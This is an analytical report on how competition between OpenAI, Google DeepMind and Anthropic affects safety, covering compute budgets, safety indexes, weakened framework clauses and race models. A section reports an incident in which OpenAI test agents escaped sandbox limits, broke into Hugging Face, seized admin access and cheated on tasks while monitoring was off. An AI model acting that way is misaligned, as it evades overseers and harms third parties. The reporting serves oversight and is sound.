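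OpenAI planned early on to become more secretive. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful in the meantime for recruitment. Musk agreed. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It still described GPT-3's size and design in detail in 2020. But when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

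Outsiders can't tell how much each of those reasons mattered. Secrecy about methods may slow a race, because rivals have to rediscover what the leader knows. It also makes the leader's mistakes harder for outside researchers to find. The email shows that OpenAI's founders already expected in 2016 that they would publish less, so competition with Google after ChatGPT cannot fully explain the secrecy.

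The commercial motive is easier to see at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported new limits on publishing research there, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists. They described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer papers today, according to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

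The scientists also said that Google DeepMind had held back work that showed its own models performing worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Withholding poor results for its own models has an obvious commercial benefit. Withholding research on OpenAI's flaws is more surprising, since publishing it would normally help Google, though OpenAI might retaliate. Either practice could keep safety findings from people who need them. The accounts come from anonymous employees, some of whom may have been annoyed about how their own papers were handled, but they are hard to dismiss because seven people described similar rules.

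A six-month delay alone would reduce publications only temporarily, because after the first six months the affected papers would appear at the old rate. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's output between 2023 and 2024, and suggested both deliberate secrecy and its new responsibility for the Gemini products as causes. But publications also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities, which had no such policy, so part of Google DeepMind's drop may come from changes across the field or from gaps in the database.

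### Where OpenAI's compute goes

A company can write a safety paper without giving up much, but every chip it uses for safety research is one it can't use to train or run a product. OpenAI's compute budget could therefore reveal more about its priorities than its papers do.

Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users), plus $1 billion of research compute spread over several years. From these reports, Epoch AI estimated that research and development used about $5 billion of compute that year. Epoch AI explained in a later analysis that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. By Epoch AI's figures, the research and development total was set to reach $9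 billion in 2025.

OpenAI was thus spending more than twice as much compute on developing models as on serving customers. A company in a race would do this, but a company without rivals would too if it cared more about AGI than about this year's sales. Epoch did link one decision to competition. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, and Epoch thought OpenAI had probably avoided a larger run because it would have taken longer and OpenAI was under strong market pressure to move quickly.

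None of these estimates measures how much compute goes to safety. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) extended the estimates to five leading developers in September, but its categories are again research, training and inference. Safety experiments fall under research and training, which also include work to make the same models more capable.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike, to find ways for people to control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

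The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of compute while OpenAI's supply was growing fast. If OpenAI had secured $4 billion worth of compute by July 2023 (an invented figure), the team's share would have been $800 million, or $200 million a year. That is 4% of the $5 billion that Epoch estimated for research and development in 2024, and about 2% of the $9 billion projected for 2025. OpenAI never published the size of the stock or a schedule for handing over the team's share, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

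OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when both leaders resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported the same month that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

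Leike had just left after a disagreement and soon joined Anthropic, so he was not neutral. But his account agrees with Fortune's on the main point, and OpenAI has not released figures that would contradict them. Both accounts support the view that OpenAI put other uses of its chips ahead of safety work. It is less certain that competition was the cause, because a company without rivals might also favour products that make money over research that may not bring returns for years.

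OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other groups, and safety research continued. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had several technical safety teams, working on topics such as interpretability, deception and control. The institute had asked how many full-time researchers and engineers each team had, which would have been among the most useful figures in the survey. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, reporting ten or more.

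OpenAI also gave $7.5 million in February 2026 to The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research. That is less than a thousandth of the compute budget that Epoch projected for research and development in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", and said in March that it would invest at least $1 billion of it within a year. It has not said how much of the money will go to keeping OpenAI's own models under control.

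### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the fourth edition of its index, published in July 2026, it assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which Google DeepMind and OpenAI both answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed descriptions of good practice rather than against each other, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades.

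| Area | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C | C | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C− | C | B |
| Information sharing | B− | B− | B+ |
| **Overall (score out of 4.3)** | **C (2.01)** | **C (2.28)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

No company did better than Anthropic's C+. OpenAI slipped from the C+ it got in the previous edition, missing that grade by 0.02 points, and its lead over Google DeepMind is also small. Both companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. A D here means the plans are vague or incomplete. Several reviewers described OpenAI and Anthropic as racing towards recursive self-improvement at the risk of an irreversible loss of control.

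The reviewers also criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its internal Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They praised OpenAI for testing a wide range of risks, and Google DeepMind for adding manipulation and misalignment to its safety framework, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs.

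The survey replies are informative because some reflect badly on the companies that gave them. OpenAI said its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished their work. It also said it had no written policy of telling the authorities if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind said it aims to share such information with governments where that would help safety. It pays outside testers and says the terms do not depend on their conclusions. Each company has the final say over which outside findings appear in its own safety documents.

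Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, while OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. The reviewers nevertheless gave OpenAI's framework a slightly better grade, because they were judging the written rules rather than how fully each company had implemented them. When the previous edition appeared, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company would keep improving safety "at pace with capabilities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI did not immediately comment.

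The index has its own biases. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, which a company trying to build superintelligence is very unlikely to do. Musk, who competes with both companies through xAI, was an early supporter of the institute, but there is little sign that this helped xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh and received an F. The larger problem is that the experts mostly graded documents, so a company that writes detailed safety policies and ignores them could score better than one that is careful but says little about it.

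The index's most useful evidence about the race comes from comparing old and new safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's first version said that it "would put on hold" development or deployment in certain cases where safeguards were not ready. The second said only that its response might involve doing so, and the third contained no such commitment. OpenAI still says it would halt development of a model at its highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Anthropic and Meta weakened similar promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

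OpenAI's clause is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than any grade or count, because it explicitly makes a rival's behaviour a reason for OpenAI to change its own safeguards. A reasonable argument for the clause is that if a careful company stopped alone, a less careful one might take the lead. But if every developer adopted the same clause, one company's lapse could lead developers to weaken their safeguards repeatedly in response to one another.

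### A closer look at Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's safety claims more closely than the index could. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published its original review and an update, and expected Anthropic to revise its report.

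Anthropic has the best overall grade in the index, so METR's conclusion suggests that grades based mostly on public documents can miss a lot. It does not show whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI is more or less safe than Anthropic. Anthropic received this criticism partly because it gave outsiders enough material to criticise. Companies that expect customers or regulators to punish them for a bad review have a competitive reason to share less.

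METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which all three companies took part, along with Meta. The assessment examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that, apart from cases noted in the report, the companies had not made it remove anything important to its conclusions. Regular reviews on these terms would let outsiders compare the companies while relying less on what each one chooses to publish.

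## What case histories show about decisions made under competition

Outsiders can compare the date of a single decision with a rival's moves, then look for other explanations. This is harder with paper counts and grades for written policies, which cover a year or more.

Timing can also be misleading evidence that a rival caused a decision. Journalists investigate launches that go wrong and rarely hear about a model that was delayed another month for tests. Rivals also release models so often that a decision can easily follow one by chance. If a company's rivals made 12 major releases a year at random times, at least one would fall in the 30 days before a given decision about 63% of the time. Nor can anyone observe what the company would have done without the rival. Timing is better evidence when people inside the company named the rival as their reason, or when the company had acted differently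 before the rival appeared. Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT meets both conditions.

### ChatGPT and Google's answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT partly because of a rival. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic, and that leaders then told them to release one within weeks. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", and a million people signed up in five days. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, Willison took the article as strong support for the theory that disagreements over safety and speed to market led to Altman's brief dismissal in 2023.

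Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured, but was holding it back. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, saying that it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It did not open Claude to customers until March 2023. Holding back a product may therefore do little to slow a race if rivals hear that it exists and assume that a launch is coming.

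Google had been cautious too. It announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let only limited groups try it. When staff asked in December 2022 whether the company had missed an opportunity, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean replied that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, according to CNBC. The same month, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper described internal slides in which Google planned a "green lane" for approving AI products faster and proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept.

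Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. A promotion for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. According to the New York Times, two employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and their group's director then edited their report to play down the risks. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks.

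Google's response to ChatGPT is some of the best evidence that a rival changed a company's attitude to risk. Google kept its chatbot from the general public for about a year and a half, then released one within four months of ChatGPT's launch. The slides connect the change to safety as well as speed. But ChatGPT's popularity also showed how many people wanted a chatbot, and a company without competitors might have launched one after learning that, though it would have had less reason to hurry.

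In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind. Pichai wrote that combining their researchers, backed by Google's compute, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" and help to build systems more safely. The merger also made sense for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, since Google had been paying for both laboratories to train separate large language models. But Google had tolerated that duplication until a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Competition probably explains the timing of the merger and the new unit's focus on Gemini. The effect on safety is much less clear, because the merger brought DeepMind's safety researchers closer to the models that Google would sell but also exposed them more to Google's deadlines.

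### Less time for tests

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March, which left about six months for safety tests. It presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew the results. The Wall Street Journal later reported that there had been nine days for tests, and that executives wanted to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

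OpenAI and its critics may be describing different tests. OpenAI reports in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months. They could have spent those months testing unfinished versions, while OpenAI's own staff had a week to test the nearly finished one. Both periods matter because late changes to a model can invalidate earlier test results.

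In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again, giving some testers only days to assess new models. People involved blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible because a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But automated tests find only the problems they are designed to look for, and one tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The reports rely on anonymous staff and give the number of days spent on testing, not the amount of testing done, so they are better evidence of pressure than of how much weaker the tests became.

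Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety report. On 9 April Fortune reported that this appeared to violate promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google published a report about a week later, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". In August a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". They cited commitments that Google and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to be open about how they assess severe risks.

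Google said that the March version was "experimental" and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It also told Time that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model. Calling the model experimental did little to protect the public, because people could already use it.

No public document connects the late report to a rival. However, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in the same month without any safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Two competitors neglecting the same practice within weeks could reflect a race to the bottom, but it could also mean that both were releasing minor updates faster than their staff could write reports.

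### OpenAI's code red and Google's change of leader

Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). At the start of December, Altman told OpenAI staff in a memo that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. He postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks after the memo. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said that the extra staff and compute had helped but that the model had been in development for months.

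The memo is direct evidence that a rival's success changed what OpenAI's staff worked on. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the work Altman put off was commercial and nobody has reported that he cancelled tests. His plan for improving ChatGPT is more troubling, because he wanted to rely more on users' ratings in training, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had relied on such ratings for a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The Journal reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of that problem.

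Google soon lost its lead. In April 2026, as Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind had to move faster, a person familiar with his remarks told Reuters. By August Google had delayed its flagship Gemini model by two months because internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. Competition can thus give a company reason to wait, since a weak release would show that it was behind. The delay could have given safety staff more time, but safety was not the reason for it.

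On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis would hand daily control of Google DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu. The two original technical leaders of Gemini left to found a start-up. At a staff meeting the next day, employees learned that some teams would move from Google DeepMind into the main company. Pichai and Hassabis presented the changes under the title *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

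Reuters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development and concluded that the reorganisation was part of Google's effort to regain the lead. Other explanations are possible. Hassabis now has fewer management duties and may prefer scientific work, and Google has been reducing DeepMind's independence since buying the company, long before Google fell behind its competitors. The departures alone would have forced Google to appoint new leaders. Nobody has reported a change in safety testing as a result of the reorganisation, but it puts more of the work under executives responsible for Google's products, which DeepMind's founders had tried to avoid.

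Google released Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners eight weeks after the announcement. It must have started building the model well before the announcement, so Argon's success is not good evidence that the new structure works.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

All these decisions involved judgement under pressure, but some companies have also written competition into their rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards during development too for a model that reaches Critical. The framework makes an exception if rivals are less careful, which allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards". Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted similar exceptions.

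| Policy | When the company may require less of itself | What it promises in return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | To confirm this rigorously, admit the change publicly, check that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
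| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific |

Google DeepMind's exception is the loosest because it does not require anyone to have released a dangerous model. The company wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

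The companies defend these clauses by pointing to marginal risk, the extra danger that one more system adds. Suppose a rival sells a model that will help anyone attack power grids. An attacker whom OpenAI turns away could use that model instead, so OpenAI's refusals would stop few attacks while hindering engineers who want to protect the grid. OpenAI would also lose customers to the less careful company.

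Critics who accept all this can still object that each company counts only the risk it adds itself. Suppose a rival's release makes a disaster 5% likely within a year, and each developer that then relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could truthfully call its own addition small, but six of them would add three points. Each company also decides for itself whether relaxing its safeguards is justified, although it has limited information about a competitor's safeguards and stands to make money by finding them inadequate.

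OpenAI wrote the condition that its safeguards stay more protective than those of the developer it is responding to "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The condition would prevent an endless decline, but the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum for everyone else. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of attempted misuse and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could go down to 25% and still keep this part of its promise.

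These details matter more as governments begin to rely on the policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria because new laws increasingly use such documents to hold developers to account. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework may also give legal force to the exceptions in it.

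There is no public sign that OpenAI has used its clause. Anthropic went beyond its own exception in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Competition can therefore weaken a safety rule even if no rival has released the dangerous model the rule describes.

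### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave up sales for the sake of safety when it decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

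The danger was at least partly real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic also had other reasons to be careful. It could have faced lawsuits and new regulation if criminals had used Mythos. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity, and serving a small group of users takes fewer chips than serving the general public. These motives are compatible with sincere concern for safety, and they suggest that caution may cost a company less than the sales it gives up.

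Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had mixed effects on its rivals. Releasing a model to selected partners first has since become common, and OpenAI and Google have both done it, as one would expect in a race to the top. But Brin demanded that Google DeepMind speed up while Anthropic was previewing Mythos. Although Anthropic limited who could use the model, announcing its capabilities was enough to put pressure on Google.

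### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to limit what a model can reach, and used weaker safeguards than its public products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got around the restrictions on internet access and improvised a message board to share what they found. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to pass the test. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's security staff discovered the activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role two days later.

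OpenAI blamed the agents' behaviour largely on training and test design. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. The agents rarely gave up, even though 198 of the 898 test tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also admitted its own failures. Its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests, and the company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its importance.

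OpenAI did not list release deadlines or rivals among the causes. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes their study of what about 1,200 agents did and how they reasoned, which found that the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours. The investigators could not have learned from this whether managers had hurried, so their findings don't settle whether haste was a cause.

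The evidence for haste comes from employees. The New York Times, in a story republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), reported seeing emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The two employees said that OpenAI added no security measures, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

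Their warning matches the gap in monitoring that OpenAI later admitted. If their account is right, OpenAI knew of a weakness that contributed to the incident and put its release dates first. That is strong evidence that deadlines influenced the decision, but weaker evidence that rivals did, because companies without competitors set deadlines too. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a press report that links the incident to competition. More than half a dozen people told the reporters that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic to build the best cybersecurity models, and some said OpenAI had received warnings that these methods could lead to a breakout.

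Some explanations do not depend on competition. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned that autumn and blamed the company's habit of releasing products and fixing problems as they appear. He wrote in The Atlantic that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the incident "indicative of just the moment that we're in", according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026). His remark emphasizes how capable models have become but does not explain why the monitoring was missing.

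A fuller inquiry could settle some of this. The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and it has asked for access to the models and their training data. To judge competition's role, investigators would also need emails, launch schedules and the names of the people who approved each test.

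### What OpenAI's halts cost it

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Some other work with Astra also had to wait until OpenAI had moved it to more secure systems.

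OpenAI may have had little choice but to pause. Safety experts told Fortune in July that the models involved might already have crossed into a category for which OpenAI's own policy required a pause (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). If so, OpenAI followed a written rule despite competition, which is encouraging for safety frameworks in general. The pause served OpenAI's own interest as well as the public's, because the agents had broken into the company's systems.

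The second halt came in September. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided on it hours after a disclosure on 25 September that agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. But according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited internet access. By OpenAI's dates, the pause began five days before the disclosure, so bad publicity from the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

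OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent, which the company had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Political pressure may have made caution more attractive that week, but it does not explain the August pause.

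OpenAI's main rivals did not pause when it did. In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Argon the day before OpenAI's second pause ended.

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total. The two halts lasted about 25 days altogether. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that is roughly one point of progress, too small a gap to rank rivals by. OpenAI was still level or nearly level with the leader in October and November. Customers did not abandon it either. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers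 to its $200 plan because Astra was using so much compute.

These figures probably understate how much the halts set OpenAI back. The halts did not stop all of its research, and models released that autumn were largely built before them, so any harm from delaying the largest training run would appear later. OpenAI might also have led clearly in October without the halts. Monitoring is the more lasting burden. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. On a fixed supply of chips, that leaves about a sixth less compute for the work itself. Rivals that monitor less can use that compute to make their models more capable.

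## What mathematical models say about racing and safety

An economist can remove one company from a mathematical model and calculate how its rival's best choice changes, which isn't possible with a case history. The economist has to assume how much each company wants to win, how dangerous haste is and what each company knows.

Most models of AI races are used to find an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own choice. In the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize of 100, it was an equilibrium for both to skip the safety tests, although each would have done better if both had tested.

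### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model is two years older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined n teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
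3. The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. Skipping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score in the race, so skill usually decides the winner if µ is 10, while recklessness usually does if µ is 0.1.

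Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives:

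s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and µ is 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If µ is 2, cutting corners gains them so little that they take every precaution, and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

The risk of disaster returns if the teams learn more. The table shows this risk for an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

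| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. With two teams, the best safety level is half the team's capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses 0.2. If every team's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 it chooses 0.3, because at any higher level the other team could drop all its precautions and win. The lead is less than 1 in three-quarters of two-team races, so the leader usually chooses less than full safety.

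More information doesn't always increase the danger. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities cause a disaster 78% of the time, compared with 67% when they also know each other's. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found two opposing effects in a model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but have reason to compete harder when they learn they are close. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were close on the public rankings of late 2026, which is the more dangerous case.

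The model's results depend heavily on enmity, which nobody has measured. Suppose a company values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 0 and a disaster at −9. Its enmity is only 0.1 on the model's scale, and two teams without information would take every precaution as long as µ was at least 0.2. A company whose leaders believed that AI could kill everyone should therefore be very careful, unless they thought a rival's victory would be nearly as bad. OpenAI's founders came close to seeing a rival's victory that way in 2017, when they feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis.

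Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose its safety level only once. Real companies can watch a rival for months and change course.

### When two companies would both slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time. They examine when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

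Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and its capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed, g. A disaster can happen only when the more capable company is above the threshold, but it can then happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

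A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both advance together, each company's profit grows at α − β. The companies discount future profits at a rate r, and the hazard rate λ is the chance per year of a disaster if none has happened yet. Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard rate to rise with the distance above the threshold, but the calculation is simplest if the rate is constant.

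Two companies start level with each other and exactly on the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year. If both pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would:

value of pacing = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

value of racing = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much when the number under its line is no larger than the one for racing. The discount rate cancels out, which leaves:

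λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up. If the threshold moves at half of full speed (g = 0.5), α − β is 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.3, profits grow by 20% a year if both companies race and by 10% if both pace. The cutoff is therefore a hazard of 10% a year.

| Hazard per year | Value if both pace | Value if both race |
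|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 6.67 |
| 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 15% | 5 | 4 |

Both companies can prefer pacing and still race. When they slow down together, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains because its rival is slower too. A company that slows down alone gets no such compensation, so caution costs it (1 − g)α instead of (1 − g)(α − β). If α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, that second cutoff is 20% a year. The two cutoffs create three regions:

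- **Below 10%:** Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because either company would do better by racing forever, whatever the other did.
- **From 10% to 20%:** Racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects from the other.
- **Above 20%:** Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. A company that is slightly ahead would slow down even if its rival never did, because it can remove the danger until the rival catches up.

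At a hazard of 15%, two companies could therefore be stuck in a race worth 4 to each, even though pacing would be worth 5. They could escape without a subsidy or a fine if each had good reason to believe that the other would slow down too.

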